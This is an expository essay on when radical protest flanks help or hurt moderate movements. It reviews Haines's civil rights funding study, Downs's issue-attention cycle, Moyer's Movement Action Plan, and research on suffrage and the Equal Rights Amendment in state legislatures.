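# Early or late: how the timing of radical protest affects moderate movements

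## What a radical flank is and what counts as helping

Most social movements contain groups that want change in the same direction but disagree about how much to demand and how hard to push. Scholars of protest call a movement's radical flank the groups whose demands or tactics the relevant audience sees as much more extreme than everyone else's. The moderates are the groups that use accepted tactics or seek partial change, and that officials might deal with. Activists have long argued about how radicals affect the moderates' chances. A group that blocks roads may make a group that petitions seem more reasonable to talk to, but it may also convince the public that the whole movement is unreasonable.

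Timing makes it harder to judge whether a radical flank helps moderates. A flank can appear before any moderate organizations exist, or after they have offices, staff and government contacts. Early radicals can't embarrass moderates who don't exist yet, but there is also nobody to secure concessions from the pressure they create. Established moderates can secure those concessions, but they also have reputations that radicals can damage. There are plausible arguments for either timing, and the research has not settled the question. Grandy and Hiatt (2023), who study how activists influence companies, call the literature unclear about when, and even whether, a radical flank strengthens a movement's influence. Some of the confusion is about facts, but much of it comes from people meaning different things by "radical" and "help".

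### Flank effects

A radical flank effect is a change that radicals cause in moderates' support, money or results. It is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose. Chenoweth and Schock (2017), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, list ways that either could happen. On the positive side, elites may find the moderates less threatening by comparison, outside supporters may turn to the moderates, or the radicals may create a crisis that the authorities settle by making concessions to the moderates. On the negative side, the government may crack down on everyone, ordinary people may stay at home, and sympathetic outsiders may back away. Positive and negative effects can occur in the same campaign and may cancel out, in which case a researcher who looks only at the final result will find no effect.

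By definition, radicals produce a flank effect only if the moderates' position changes, whether the radicals win something for themselves or ruin themselves.

The term goes back to the political scientist Jo Freeman, who in 1975 wrote of a radical flank in the American women's movement. In Chenoweth and Schock's account of that work, lesbian and socialist feminists demanded more than the mainstream groups would, which raised the bargaining power of reform organizations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW). Freeman (1978) later described this as a division of labor, "with pressure coming from one and conciliation from another". Freeman added that the groups have to be separate organizations, so that none of them must answer for what the others do, a condition that later discussions sometimes omit.

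### Demands and tactics

Chenoweth and Schock say a group can be radical in its methods, in how much change it seeks, or in its rhetoric, which includes its willingness to compromise. These kinds of radicalism often go together, but not always. Within a decade, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), an American civil rights group, went from being radical in one way and moderate in another to the reverse.

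In 1961 CORE started the Freedom Rides, in which black and white passengers rode buses together into the segregated South. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), the young members of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) supplied much of the tactical leadership for those rides and for the sit-ins. These tactics were radical for the time, but their goal was an end to legal segregation, which the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had been pursuing in the courts for decades.

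By 1967 CORE had embraced Black Power and dropped the word "multiracial" from its mission statement. That year its Cleveland chapter used a Ford Foundation grant partly for a voter registration drive, a highly conventional tactic. The grant still caused a national controversy. Rockefeller Archive Center's *Big Philanthropy and Social Justice* describes how it became a main subject of questioning when the foundation's president appeared before Congress in 1969.

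The distinction matters because radical demands and radical tactics may have opposite effects. Chenoweth and Schock cite Deana Rohlinger's research on the American anti-abortion movement, where moderate organizations could benefit from the more extreme rhetoric of rigid groups but had to distance themselves once those groups turned to violence. Findings about violent tactics are therefore weak evidence about groups that only make bolder demands, and findings about those groups can't justify sabotage.

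### Radical to whom, and when

Herbert Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, defines a group as radical or moderate by how much legitimacy outside audiences grant to its aims, rhetoric and tactics, so a group can move from one category to the other without changing itself. The NAACP is the standard example. Morgan (1990), reviewing Haines's work in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, repeats his observation that people once called the NAACP radical. It became moderate in the 1960s largely because less patient groups arrived.

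Audiences also disagree at the same moment about how radical a group is. NOW was the respectable mainstream in Freeman's 1975 account. In 1976 it was the outside pressure group at the Democratic convention, while the Republican women's task force asked it to stay away from the Republican convention because of its "pinko" reputation. Audiences also saw Martin Luther King Jr. differently. In 1967, Ford Foundation staff listed his Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) among the "more militant" organizations. In 1965, Malcolm X had come to Selma, Alabama, offering himself as the alternative to King. If white people understood what that alternative was, he said, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King."

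If the audience's reaction decides who counts as radical, a fair test of the theory has to specify the audience and the date before looking at how the campaign ended. Otherwise, researchers might label the winners moderate because they won.

### Five things "help" may mean

People who say that radicals helped a movement may have any of these in mind:

1. Attention. More people hear of the issue, or rank it as more important.
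2. Support for the moderates. More people agree with them, join them or identify with them.
3. The moderates' income.
4. Concessions, such as a seat at talks, a favorable vote or a new law.
5. Enforcement. Officials carry out what they conceded.

The last item is easy to forget. In 1965, a year after the Civil Rights Act passed, Christopher Edley, a program officer at the Ford Foundation, argued that the foundation should do more to help put the act into practice.

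None of the five guarantees the next, and a single kind of action can push two of them in opposite directions. In *The War at Home*, McAdam and Su compared protests against the Vietnam War, as reported in the *New York Times*, with votes in Congress on the war from 1965 to 1973. When protests involved violence by demonstrators or damage to property, Congress was more likely to vote for peace but acted on the war more slowly. Large, peaceful demonstrations were associated with faster action but a lower likelihood of voting for peace. McAdam and Su call their results somewhat mixed, and they did not measure effects on moderate organizations. Still, whether the violent protests "worked" depends on whether success is judged by the direction of the votes or the number of them.

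Attention has the same problem, because protest can draw it to an issue other than the protesters' cause. Chenoweth and Schock report work by Omar Wasow on the 1960s, in which more frequent violent protest led survey respondents to name law and order as the country's greatest priority, while more frequent nonviolent protest led them to name civil rights.

This helps explain why published findings clash. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, blame the disagreement partly on the variety of outcomes that researchers choose, and their own survey of the literature bears them out. In one study a radical campaign against fossil fuels improved the way the media framed the climate debate. In another, the Green Party lost votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. Those results do not contradict each other. (Dasch and colleagues' own experiments measured a third thing,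 people's stated willingness to take part or donate.)

### Haines and the money

The best-known evidence for a positive flank effect concerns the third item, income. Haines published it first in a 1984 article on civil rights funding from 1957 to 1970 and then in a book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970* (1988). He argued against a common view that militants had provoked a white backlash and so hurt the movement.

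According to Morgan, Haines ranked seven organizations from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, SCLC, CORE and SNCC. He gathered data on each organization's "exogenous income", meaning money from outside individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies or government. The book's figures cover 1952 to 1970. If the moderates' outside income rose as radicals became more prominent, Haines would count that as a positive flank effect, and if it fell, as a negative one.

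The moderate groups' income generally increased from 1957, and the movement's total grew dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE fell. In a 1966 article, *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism*, JTA reported that SCLC's contributions had dropped from $1.5 million in 1965 to under $1 million and that SNCC's were running 40 to 45 percent below normal for the time of year, while the NAACP was reaching "a new peak".

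The gains were very uneven. *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, charts the income of all seven organizations on a scale that runs to $16 million a year. Without the Urban League, the scale runs only to $3.5 million. Totals for "the moderates' income" in the late 1960s therefore largely reflect the Urban League's income.

Haines inferred that the radicals had increased the moderates' funding, because white donors and institutions supported the moderates when they found the radicals more alarming. He made a similar argument about legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two other major laws of those years during a racial crisis, and these laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League.

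The Ford Foundation's archives offer some direct support for this reading, and they are stronger evidence than the correlation alone because they bear on motive. Between 1965 and 1970, Ford's grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5 to 40 percent of its domestic program spending. The Urban League received by far the most, just over $4 million a year by 1970, and SNCC never received anything. As riots peaked in 1967 and Black Power gained ground, uneasy staff members tried to prop up the movement's moderating forces, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center's history.

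But the same history contains other explanations for the money. In 1965 Edley was pressing for civil rights grants, citing the new Civil Rights Act. In 1966 McGeorge Bundy became Ford's president, replacing one under whom the staff had regarded race as a forbidden subject. Ford also preferred long-established grantees in every field, so the Urban League might have received the most money even without radicals. The National Park Service's *National Urban League (NUL)* also credits Whitney Young, who led the League through the 1960s, with turning a relatively passive organization into one that fought aggressively, and donors may have liked the change.

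The radicals' losses also have another possible explanation. Donors told reporters in 1966 that they were leaving CORE over antisemitism, after a local official publicly said that Hitler had not killed enough Jews. One prominent fundraiser switched his support to the Urban League. That counts as a gain for a moderate group at a radical group's expense, but it was a transfer within the movement caused by a particular scandal, so it provides little evidence about whether militancy brings in new money.

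The sociologists Jenkins and Eckert offer a broader explanation in a 1986 study, summarized in the University of Wisconsin–Madison slides. They too found that outside money followed protest, that most of it went to moderates, and that it declined after 1973, once disruption had died down. But on their account, donors could have been responding to black protest as a whole rather than to the contrast between a radical wing and a moderate one.

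The dates are also a problem for Haines's argument. The moderates' income began to climb in 1957, but SNCC was not founded until 1960. The Black Panthers, one of the groups whose threat he thought had helped to produce the legislation, formed in 1966, after all four laws had passed. He could reply, correctly, that other people had looked radical enough in 1957, but his theory is hard to test if he can always count someone as radical.

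Morgan also points out that Haines had to estimate, or do without, 46 percent of the income figures. The gaps are worst for the radical groups, because SCLC and CORE would not disclose their full accounts, so the evidence that the moderates' income rose is stronger than the evidence that the radicals' income fell. The Panthers and the Black Muslims are important to his argument but do not appear in the income data.

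Even if Haines was right about the cause, Chenoweth and Schock object that funding is a means, and that studies like his confuse such intermediate goals with lasting political results. Money can even change what an organization is for. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Francis (2019) found that money from the Garland Fund, the NAACP's biggest funder in an earlier period, helped move the organization's focus from lynching to education. A study that measured success by funding alone would count those years as a success and miss this change.

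The study therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that outside money for moderate civil rights groups grew while parts of the movement were radicalizing, and that at least one large donor gave partly for that reason. It also covers only a period when moderate groups were already well established. The Urban League dated from 1910, and a Library of Congress chronology, *National Urban League*, lists 63 affiliates and a combined national and local budget of $3 million in 1960. The NAACP was older still and had won *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case against school segregation, in 1954. Ford's staff admitted that such groups were "old hat" but funded them because they had the reputation, networks and organization to use a large grant. A donor whom the militants had frightened in the 1960s already knew which groups to fund. We cannot infer from Haines's figures what would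 have happened to that money if there had been no moderate organization to receive it.

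## How public attention to a problem rises and falls

The moderate groups Haines studied already had offices and budgets when the militants appeared. But a radical flank can also be early or late relative to public attention, appearing while most people are just discovering a problem or after they have lost interest in it. An issue's attention stage is its place in this rise and fall. If attention follows a regular course, activists who can tell which stage they are in could in principle choose when to act.

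The best-known account is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He thought that public alarm about most American domestic "crises" has less to do with changes in real conditions than with a recurring pattern of rising interest followed by boredom. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

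### The five stages

In the first, pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Downs argued that conditions are usually far worse at this stage than when the public notices them, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

The next stage is alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Often a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes people suddenly aware of the problem. Downs thought they respond with enthusiasm rather than despair partly because American voters press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution. Americans also tend to think that the obstacles to progress lie outside the structure of society, so that enough effort will remove them without fundamental change.

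In the third stage people gradually realize what significant progress would require. It would take money, but Downs puts more weight on the fact that the problem often results from arrangements that benefit some people, sometimes millions. Cars cause congestion and smog, but they also let millions of people get around. Many white suburbanites valued living apart from black people and the poor, and they could not keep that separation while giving everyone equal access to the suburbs. The public therefore discovers that a reform that depends on its concern would also require it to give something up.

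Downs argues that when people realize how much a solution would require, they react in three ways, usually in some combination: they get discouraged, they suppress thoughts of the problem because they find it threatening, or they get bored. These reactions explain why people think about the problem less, and don't just want the solution less. Interest then declines gradually, which is the fourth stage. By this time another problem is usually in its second stage and has the advantage of being new.

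In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. It differs from an undiscovered problem because the government may have created agencies and programs while interest was high, and Downs thought these almost always persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was set up early in the War on Poverty and still existed when he wrote, although poverty had faded as a central issue.

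Downs expected only some issues to follow this pattern, generally those with three features. First, a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do, so most people's own lives don't keep reminding them of it. Second, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. Downs wrote that while television showed the riots every night, people paid attention to their causes, but that this interest fell sharply when the coverage stopped. His account implies that disruption can hold the public's attention for a time but does not lower the costs of solving the problem, which eventually drive people away.

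This third condition is close to circular, since the usual sign that a problem is no longer exciting is that people have stopped paying attention to it. The first two are more useful because an analyst can check them before the cycle ends.

### What the peak leaves behind

Downs based his cycle on his impressions of the environmental issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested parts of it with data on the federal government. Peters and Hogwood counted 2,071 times that the government created, replaced or abolished an organization between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted these changes by policy area. This measures the government's attention, which may differ from the public's.

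Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times. Each percentage is the share of an area's activity that fell in its peak decade.

| Peak decade | Policy areas |
| --- | --- |
| 1930s | Public works 53%, commerce 33%, agriculture 32% |
| 1940s | Defense 61%, housing 34%, international affairs 32% |
| 1950s | None |
| 1960s | Welfare 40%, transportation 31% |
| 1970s (to mid-1982) | Environment 67%, energy 54%, health 44%, justice 44%, education 37%, economic policy 34%, natural resources 29% |

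Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country, a standard measure of salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. Public concern and organizational activity peaked in the same decade in seven of the twelve areas they could match. Activity peaked in the decade after concern did in four areas, and before concern only in social welfare.

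On Downs's claim about what outlasts the peak, they found that activity was on average 66 percent higher after a peak decade than before it. This average covers only defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation. It leaves out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s. The government made about 16 housing changes per decade after that peak, no more than in the seven years before it. Education may not belong in the average, because its total activity was still rising in the 1970s. The whole government was also busier in the 1970s than in the 1950s. Transportation accounted for 7 percent of all changes in the 1950s, 11 percent in the 1960s and 4 percent in the 1970s, so its share was lower after the peak than before it. The data do support the weaker claim that government activity rarely disappears after a peak.

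The organization that survives is often a replacement for the original. In commerce, replacements of existing organizations made up 38 percent of the changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s. A successor agency likewise replaced the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO) in 1975.

Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs does not make clear whether people realize the costs before or after the government acts, which matters a great deal for movements. If people realize them before, interest may fade with nothing enacted. Otherwise, the surge of interest has already produced agencies with staff, budgets and clients, who often have a right to be consulted, and these remain after the public loses interest. Peters and Hogwood thought that costs often become apparent only once officials try to carry out a law. German coverage of renewable energy seems to fit this. *Triangulating Temporal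 Dynamics in Multilingual Swiss Online News* (2026) cites a 17-year study by Dehler-Holland, Schumacher and Fichtner in which coverage of the country's Renewable Energy Act moved from optimism to concern about costs after the act had become law.

The order probably varies by issue. A movement that has won nothing by the end of the second stage may have missed its chance if the costs were plain from the start. If the costs emerge late, moderates may still have an agency to work with long after the public has lost interest.

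### Other explanations of the same curve

Downs explains the decline mainly by what people learn about the problem itself. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk give more weight to the other things people could attend to. They treat public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a limited "carrying capacity", and members of the public have limited time, money and compassion for matters beyond their immediate concerns. Coverage in one arena encourages coverage in another, so a prominent problem gains still more attention until it reaches these limits or stops seeming dramatic.

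Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020), in *Junk News Bubbles*, turned part of this theory into a simple mathematical model. Each issue *i* has a share of total attention, π, at time *t*. Its potential share in the next period is:

potential share = πᵢ(t) + α[πᵢ(t) − πᵢ(t−1)] + ε

The number α is the extra boost that media and users give to whatever is trending, and ε is random noise. The model then sets any negative share to zero and divides every share by the total, so that they add up to 100 percent. Suppose an issue rises from 10 to 14 percent and α is 0.5. Without noise for that issue, its potential share is 14 + 0.5 × 4 = 16 percent. If all the potential shares add up to 105 percent, the issue gets about 15.2 percent. Its gain has shrunk from 4 points to just over 1, so the next boost will be smaller. Once the share starts to fall, the α term pushes it down further.

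This toy model leaves out wars, disasters and other outside shocks, and Castaldo and colleagues did not fit it to data. But it produces rises and falls in attention similar to those researchers have observed in real media, even though nobody in the model learns about costs. A rise and fall in attention is therefore weak evidence for Downs's explanation.

Downs says that a newer problem usually helps push the old one aside. It is therefore a little unfair that many researchers fault him for overlooking competing issues, as Nisbet and Huge (2006) report in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*. But competition can explain why some peaks in attention are so much lower than others, which Downs does not. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that it had found StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed,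 in taco shells. Companies recalled millions of boxes of food. Press attention to plant biotechnology reached a record but was still modest next to other science and food stories of the time, and polls showed little change in public concern. Nisbet and Huge blame this partly on the presidential race and the disputed vote count in Florida.

However, problems do not always compete for a fixed amount of attention. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) followed reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after the Iran–US–Israel war began in February 2026. Nearly half of the users who had focused on Russia's war in Ukraine switched their main focus to the new war. Attention to Israel and Palestine tended to rise with attention to the new war, presumably because the conflicts are related. Three months later, many users had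 partly returned to their old interests.

Public attention to a problem can also fall while worry about it persists. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that attention to climate change fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. A movement in that position still has the public's agreement, even though it has temporarily lost their attention.

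Another objection is that attention may move in steps. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* outlines punctuated-equilibrium theory, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed. According to the theory, the same institutions produce many small adjustments and occasionally a radical departure from past policy. How people define an issue matters a great deal, because a new definition can draw in new participants and move decisions from specialist agencies to Congress. Policy need not return to where it was afterwards.

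Attention to a problem can rise in lasting steps as well as in cycles. Barkemeyer and Holt (2011), in *Media coverage of sustainable development issues*, examined 112 newspapers from around the world and found a clear upward trend in coverage of sustainability. Coverage of climate change rose and fell in cycles, while coverage of sustainable development was closer to a series of jumps, with no return to the earlier low levels. Downs expected attention to settle above its original level, so a modest step fits his account, but a jump with no decline is harder to reconcile with it.

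Baumgartner and Jones's work also complicates his optimism about the institutions that remain after public attention peaks. According to Nisbet and Huge, early enthusiasm for nuclear energy and pesticides created institutions that promoted those industries. To break up these institutions, opponents later had to redefine the issues and take them to more openly political bodies. An agency created by public enthusiasm can thus obstruct later reformers.

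Some issues don't lose public attention on a predictable schedule. Peters and Hogwood point out that nobody could have expected the public to lose interest in the Second World War out of boredom. The war falls outside Downs's conditions because it affected nearly everyone. The environment, his own example, is harder to classify. Kenneth Hornback's dissertation found that the share of Americans who leaned toward the environmental movement fell from 16.6 percent in 1970 to 9.8 percent in 1972, which looks like an early fourth stage. But Donella Meadows (1995) recalled media hype lasting almost a decade after the first Earth Day in 1970, and by 1995 she had seen the media go through two full cycles on the subject. *Media attention for climate change around the world* found that coverage of climate change grew between 1996 and 2010 in all 27 countries it examined.

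Downs's account cannot be tested if every fall in coverage counts as stage four and every rise counts as one of the revivals he predicted for the fifth stage, because any record of coverage would then fit it. A testable version would predict that people talk more about costs before interest declines, and that interest then settles above its old level. The prediction about costs is more useful because the competition model does not require it.

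### Recognizing a stage while it is happening

Even if Downs is right about how attention moves, activists have to act before they have seen the whole curve. Take an invented problem and suppose that a group of newspapers publishes the following numbers of articles about it in nine successive months: 20, 22, 19, 85, 140, 210, 190, 150, 120. Coverage has fallen for three months in a row and is 43 percent below its peak. It would be natural to conclude that the fourth stage has begun. Here are two ways the series could continue:

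| Month | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest fades | 95 | 75 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Interest revives | 160 | 230 | 280 | 265 | 240 | 250 |

If interest fades, month 6 was the peak, the decline was stage four, and coverage settles at about twice its original level, as Downs would expect. If interest revives, the decline was a pause within stage two, perhaps because newspapers spent a few months covering an election. The first nine months are identical in both cases, so nobody could distinguish them from those numbers alone. The same would be true of monthly counts of articles about AI risk.

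Even in smoothed data, a decline in coverage is hard to spot early. Coverage averages 145 articles in months 4 to 6 and 153 in months 7 to 9, so someone who looks at quarterly figures in month 9 will think it is still growing. In the fading series, the quarterly average first drops in month 12, six months after the peak.

Past cases suggest that public attention usually fades in the months after a peak but later revives. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) used an algorithm to find 48 peaks in news coverage of nine issues. Only eight were followed by another peak on the same issue within six months, but the issues averaged more than five peaks each. The algorithm identified these peaks using coverage from before and after each one. Forecasting from only the early part of a curve is much harder. *Social Physics* (2026), a review of research on collective behavior, notes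 that early dynamics alone are a poor guide to how far something will spread. It also reports that periods of collective interest are getting shorter, so the length of older cycles may be of little help in forecasting.

The stage a problem appears to be in can also depend on how attention is measured. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that discussion of climate change on Twitter declined from 2019 to 2021, although traditional media covered the subject more in 2021.

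The second of the five stages is the easiest to recognize as it happens, because coverage rises steeply from a low base and politicians talk confidently about solving the problem. The third can be partly recognized, but only by reading the articles or surveying the public about costs, since the number of articles may not change. Even then, an observer may conclude too early that the third stage has begun, because a proposal's opponents will complain about its costs from the first day.

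The pre-problem stage can be identified only in hindsight, because using the label means assuming that the public will eventually discover the problem, and many problems never get that far. An issue in the fifth stage may get just as little coverage, but an observer can check at the time that attention has already peaked and, often, that an agency or a law exists. The observer can't tell whether the quiet will last. The start of the fourth stage is the hardest to identify, because a decline has to continue for many months before anyone can rule out a second, higher peak. By then it is too late to act while attention is at its height.

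## Organizational and legislative stages: other meanings of early and late

Counting newspaper articles can show how much attention a problem gets, but not whether officials have anyone to negotiate with or a bill to negotiate over. A movement's organizational stage is how far it has got in building lasting groups with staff, money, members and access to officials. A demand's policy stage is how far it has moved from being ignored to being on the agenda, voted on, enacted and enforced. Both stages can be early when public attention peaks, or late when hardly anyone is paying attention.

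### The life cycle of a movement

The standard account of how movements organize has four stages and goes back to the American sociologist Herbert Blumer. Christiansen (2024) writes in *Four Stages of Social Movements* that Blumer called them social ferment, popular excitement, formalization and institutionalization. Later scholars renamed them emergence, coalescence, bureaucratization and decline.

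During emergence, people are unhappy but act alone, for example by complaining to friends or writing to a newspaper. Any organizations that exist mostly try to spread the discontent. During coalescence, unhappy people find one another, agree on who is responsible, acquire leaders and often hold mass demonstrations. During bureaucratization, trained staff take over the daily work, organizations form coalitions, and leaders may get regular access to politicians. Christiansen thinks many movements fizzle out because they never reach this stage and volunteers can't stay excited indefinitely. Decline, the last stage, can come from success, organizational failure, repression, acceptance into the mainstream, or co-optation, in which leaders come to identify with the officials they were supposed to be pressing.

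Moderates who can negotiate may already exist when radicals act in the first two stages, although the life cycle seems to imply that they come later. Christiansen's main example is the American civil rights movement of the early 1950s, which he puts in the emergence stage because a new wave of mass protest was only beginning. By then the NAACP, an experienced moderate organization, was more than forty years old and about to win *Brown v. Board of Education*. The age of the protests is therefore a poor guide to whether moderates exist, and one has to look for their organizations instead.

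There is some evidence that protest as a whole became more organized. *A movement society evaluated* (2005) used data on more than 19,000 American protest events between 1960 and 1986. The share of events with at least one movement organization present rose over the period, as the life cycle would suggest, but the number of organizations at each event and the number of protests both fell. These figures also combine many movements, so the share could have risen because new, better-organized movements replaced old ones, even if no single movement matured as Blumer described.

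Christiansen also lists many exceptions. Some movements never get beyond coalescence, some refuse on principle to build formal organizations, and some go quiet for years and then return. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical American student group of the 1960s, collapsed into factions and reappeared in the early 2000s. The sociologist Charles Tilly objected to the idea that movements repeat one sequence, which he said would suit theorists but does not happen. Open Oregon's *10.4 Stages of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, nevertheless credits the four stages to Blumer and Tilly together. The life cycle is best read as a list of conditions that a movement may be in, which do not reliably follow one another in order.

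### Moyer's plan for activists

Bill Moyer, an American activist and trainer, wanted a sequence that activists could use. In the spring of 1977, 1,414 members of the Clamshell Alliance went to jail after occupying the site of a nuclear power plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The following February, Moyer met 45 of the group's organizers. He expected them to be proud, but they were convinced that they had failed. He stayed up most of the night writing a framework to persuade them otherwise. That framework became *The Movement Action Plan* (Moyer, 1987), a guide to eight stages of successful movements.

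The table below follows Moyer's plan. The last stage comes from a summary by the Commons Library, an online archive for activists. The percentages are Moyer's estimates of the share of people who oppose current policy.

| Stage | What happens | Public opposed | The movement's task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Normal times | Few people notice the problem | 10–15% | Document it |
| 2. Failure of institutions | Professional groups use hearings and courts, and usually lose | 10–20% | Prove that official channels don't work |
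| 3. Ripening conditions | New local groups form and grow impatient with the older ones | 30% | Train people and try small protests |
| 4. Take-off | A shocking event and a nonviolent campaign make the problem news | 30–50% | Get the whole society to discuss it |
| 5. Perceived failure | Many activists despair, and some turn militant | 50% | Recover, and recognize the progress made |
| 6. Majority support | Local organizing spreads, and official channels start to work | 65–85% | Win over the public and propose alternatives |
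| 7. Success | Officials change the policy or lose power | Large majority | Keep up pressure until the change is real |
| 8. Continuing the struggle | The movement builds on its success | Not given | Pursue further change |

Stage five happens at the same time as stage six, because the activists who despair haven't noticed that the public is coming round.

Moyer later matched activists' roles to stages. *Menjalankan Demokrasi* (Moyer, McAllister and colleagues, 2019), the Indonesian translation of their 2001 book *Doing Democracy*, describes four roles: citizen, rebel, change agent and reformer. Rebels, who use nonviolent direct action, matter most at take-off. Change agents, who organize and educate ordinary people, take the lead once a majority agrees. Reformers then turn that agreement into laws and policies by lobbying, suing and negotiating, and check that officials carry them out. Reformers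 have little power of their own and depend on the pressure the grassroots can apply.

This is close to a theory of radical flanks, but the case for very early radical action requires a different order from Moyer's. His professional organizations, with their national offices and boards of directors, are already at work in stage one, and the rebels arrive in stage four. Moyer therefore recommends disruption before most of the public agrees, but after moderates exist. His category of rebels also excludes part of what others would call a radical flank. He regarded violence and property destruction as ineffective ways to play the rebel role, and thought that the militant splinter groups of stage five "invariably do more harm than good". He named one such group at Seabrook but did not measure the harm.

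Moyer meant the sequence, the opinion figures and the slump in morale after take-off to describe how movements develop. He also advised activists on which roles to play, and told them to stay strictly nonviolent and not to judge a young movement by whether officials have changed their minds. He said openly that he wanted to give activists hope, which a framework can do even if it is inaccurate.

The evidence for the description is thin. *Doing Democracy*, by Moyer, Finley and colleagues, includes five case studies on civil rights, nuclear energy, gay and lesbian rights, breast cancer and globalization. Moyer wrote the first two himself. The Commons Library also lists a thesis on a Swedish conservation society and a paper on opposition to coal seam gas in Australia. Both apply the plan to campaigns that had done well, so neither can show how often campaigns at the same stage do badly.

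Moyer's figures also show that the decline of nuclear energy began before the movement's take-off in 1977. In the early 1970s, American utilities ordered more than 25 reactors a year. In 1975 and 1976 combined, they ordered six and cancelled more than 20, and the number operating, ordered or under construction fell from 260 to 237. The total fell much further after take-off, to 123 by 1987, and the movement may have hastened the decline. Local opponents had also been fighting reactors since before take-off. But building costs and interest rates, which Moyer dismissed as explanations, could account for why the decline began when it did.

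Stage five is the hardest part of the plan to test, because the signs that Moyer told activists were normal for a winning movement would also be expected in a losing one. These signs are shrinking crowds, stubborn officials and press reports of the movement's death. Opinion surveys could help to distinguish the two, because a movement in stage six should have a growing majority on its side. Surveys could ask separately about awareness of the problem, opposition to current policy, and support for the movement's alternative, as the charts that the Ulex Project (2021) adapted from Moyer's work do. In Moyer's account, even when up to 85 percent of people oppose a policy, only about half want to change the status quo, because the rest fear the alternatives more.

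Even good advice about changing roles may be hard to follow. King and Cornwall (2005), in *Specialists and Generalists*, studied the tactics of American state suffrage movements between 1866 and 1918 and found that activists kept using familiar tactics unless they suffered a major defeat. If that is typical, a movement that needs rebels one year and reformers the next will probably have to draw them from different groups.

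Moyer's most useful point here is that stages apply to individual demands rather than to a whole movement. In 1987 he put the effort to prevent an American invasion of Nicaragua in stage seven, the effort to end aid to the Contra rebels there in stage six, and the effort to secure a regional peace settlement in stage three. Many of the same people worked on all three.

### Influence at different points in a legislature

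Political researchers can follow a demand more precisely by tracking bills. In *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005) observe that each step in the legislative process has stricter rules and greater consequences than the one before. They therefore expect that movements should have less influence at later steps. Meeting the stricter rules uses up movements' limited resources, and legislators who were happy to support a bill when nothing depended on it may withdraw their support once their votes could make it law.

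King and colleagues tested this on woman suffrage legislation in the American states. They compared how much differences in the movements' organization and tactics affected whether legislators took up the issue and how they then voted. Legislators took up the issue in response to suffragists, but differences between the movements mattered less once bills reached a vote.

Woman suffrage measures could face stricter rules at later legislative stages. Wisconsin legislators introduced suffrage bills as early as 1856, decades before any had a strong chance of enactment, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. Introducing a bill required little more than a willing legislator. In *Woman suffrage by federal constitutional amendment* (1917), the suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt explained that after an Alabama bill failed in 1915, its supporters had to wait four years for the next legislative session.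 They would then need a three-fifths vote, followed by a referendum in which the amendment had to win a majority of everyone who voted for candidates at that election.

That last rule is harsher than it sounds, because skipping the question has the same effect as voting no. Suppose 100,000 people vote for candidates, but only 70,000 of them vote on suffrage, 45,000 in favor and 25,000 against. Suffrage fails with 64 percent of the votes on the question, because it needed more than 50,000.

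In *The Stages of the Policy Process and the Equal Rights Amendment, 1972–1982* (2006), Sarah Soule and Brayden King applied the same theory to the Equal Rights Amendment (ERA), a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination by government. Congress sent the amendment to the states in 1972, but only 35 of the required 38 had approved it by the 1982 deadline. Soule and King followed the amendment through successive stages in the state legislatures and found, as in the suffrage study, that movement organizations had more influence at the earlier stages.

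*Who Stopped the Equal Rights Amendment?* (Strickland, 2025) examines the final votes on the ERA, using 6,952 votes by state legislators from 1973 to 1982 and lists of registered lobbyists from 374 legislative sessions between 1969 and 1982. The amendment's text was the same in every state, so wording could not explain differences in the votes. The number of lobbyists for or against the ERA was correlated with Republicans' votes but not with Democrats'. Strickland estimated how legislators would have voted without any lobbyists and concluded that lobbying probably did not change whether the amendment was ratified.

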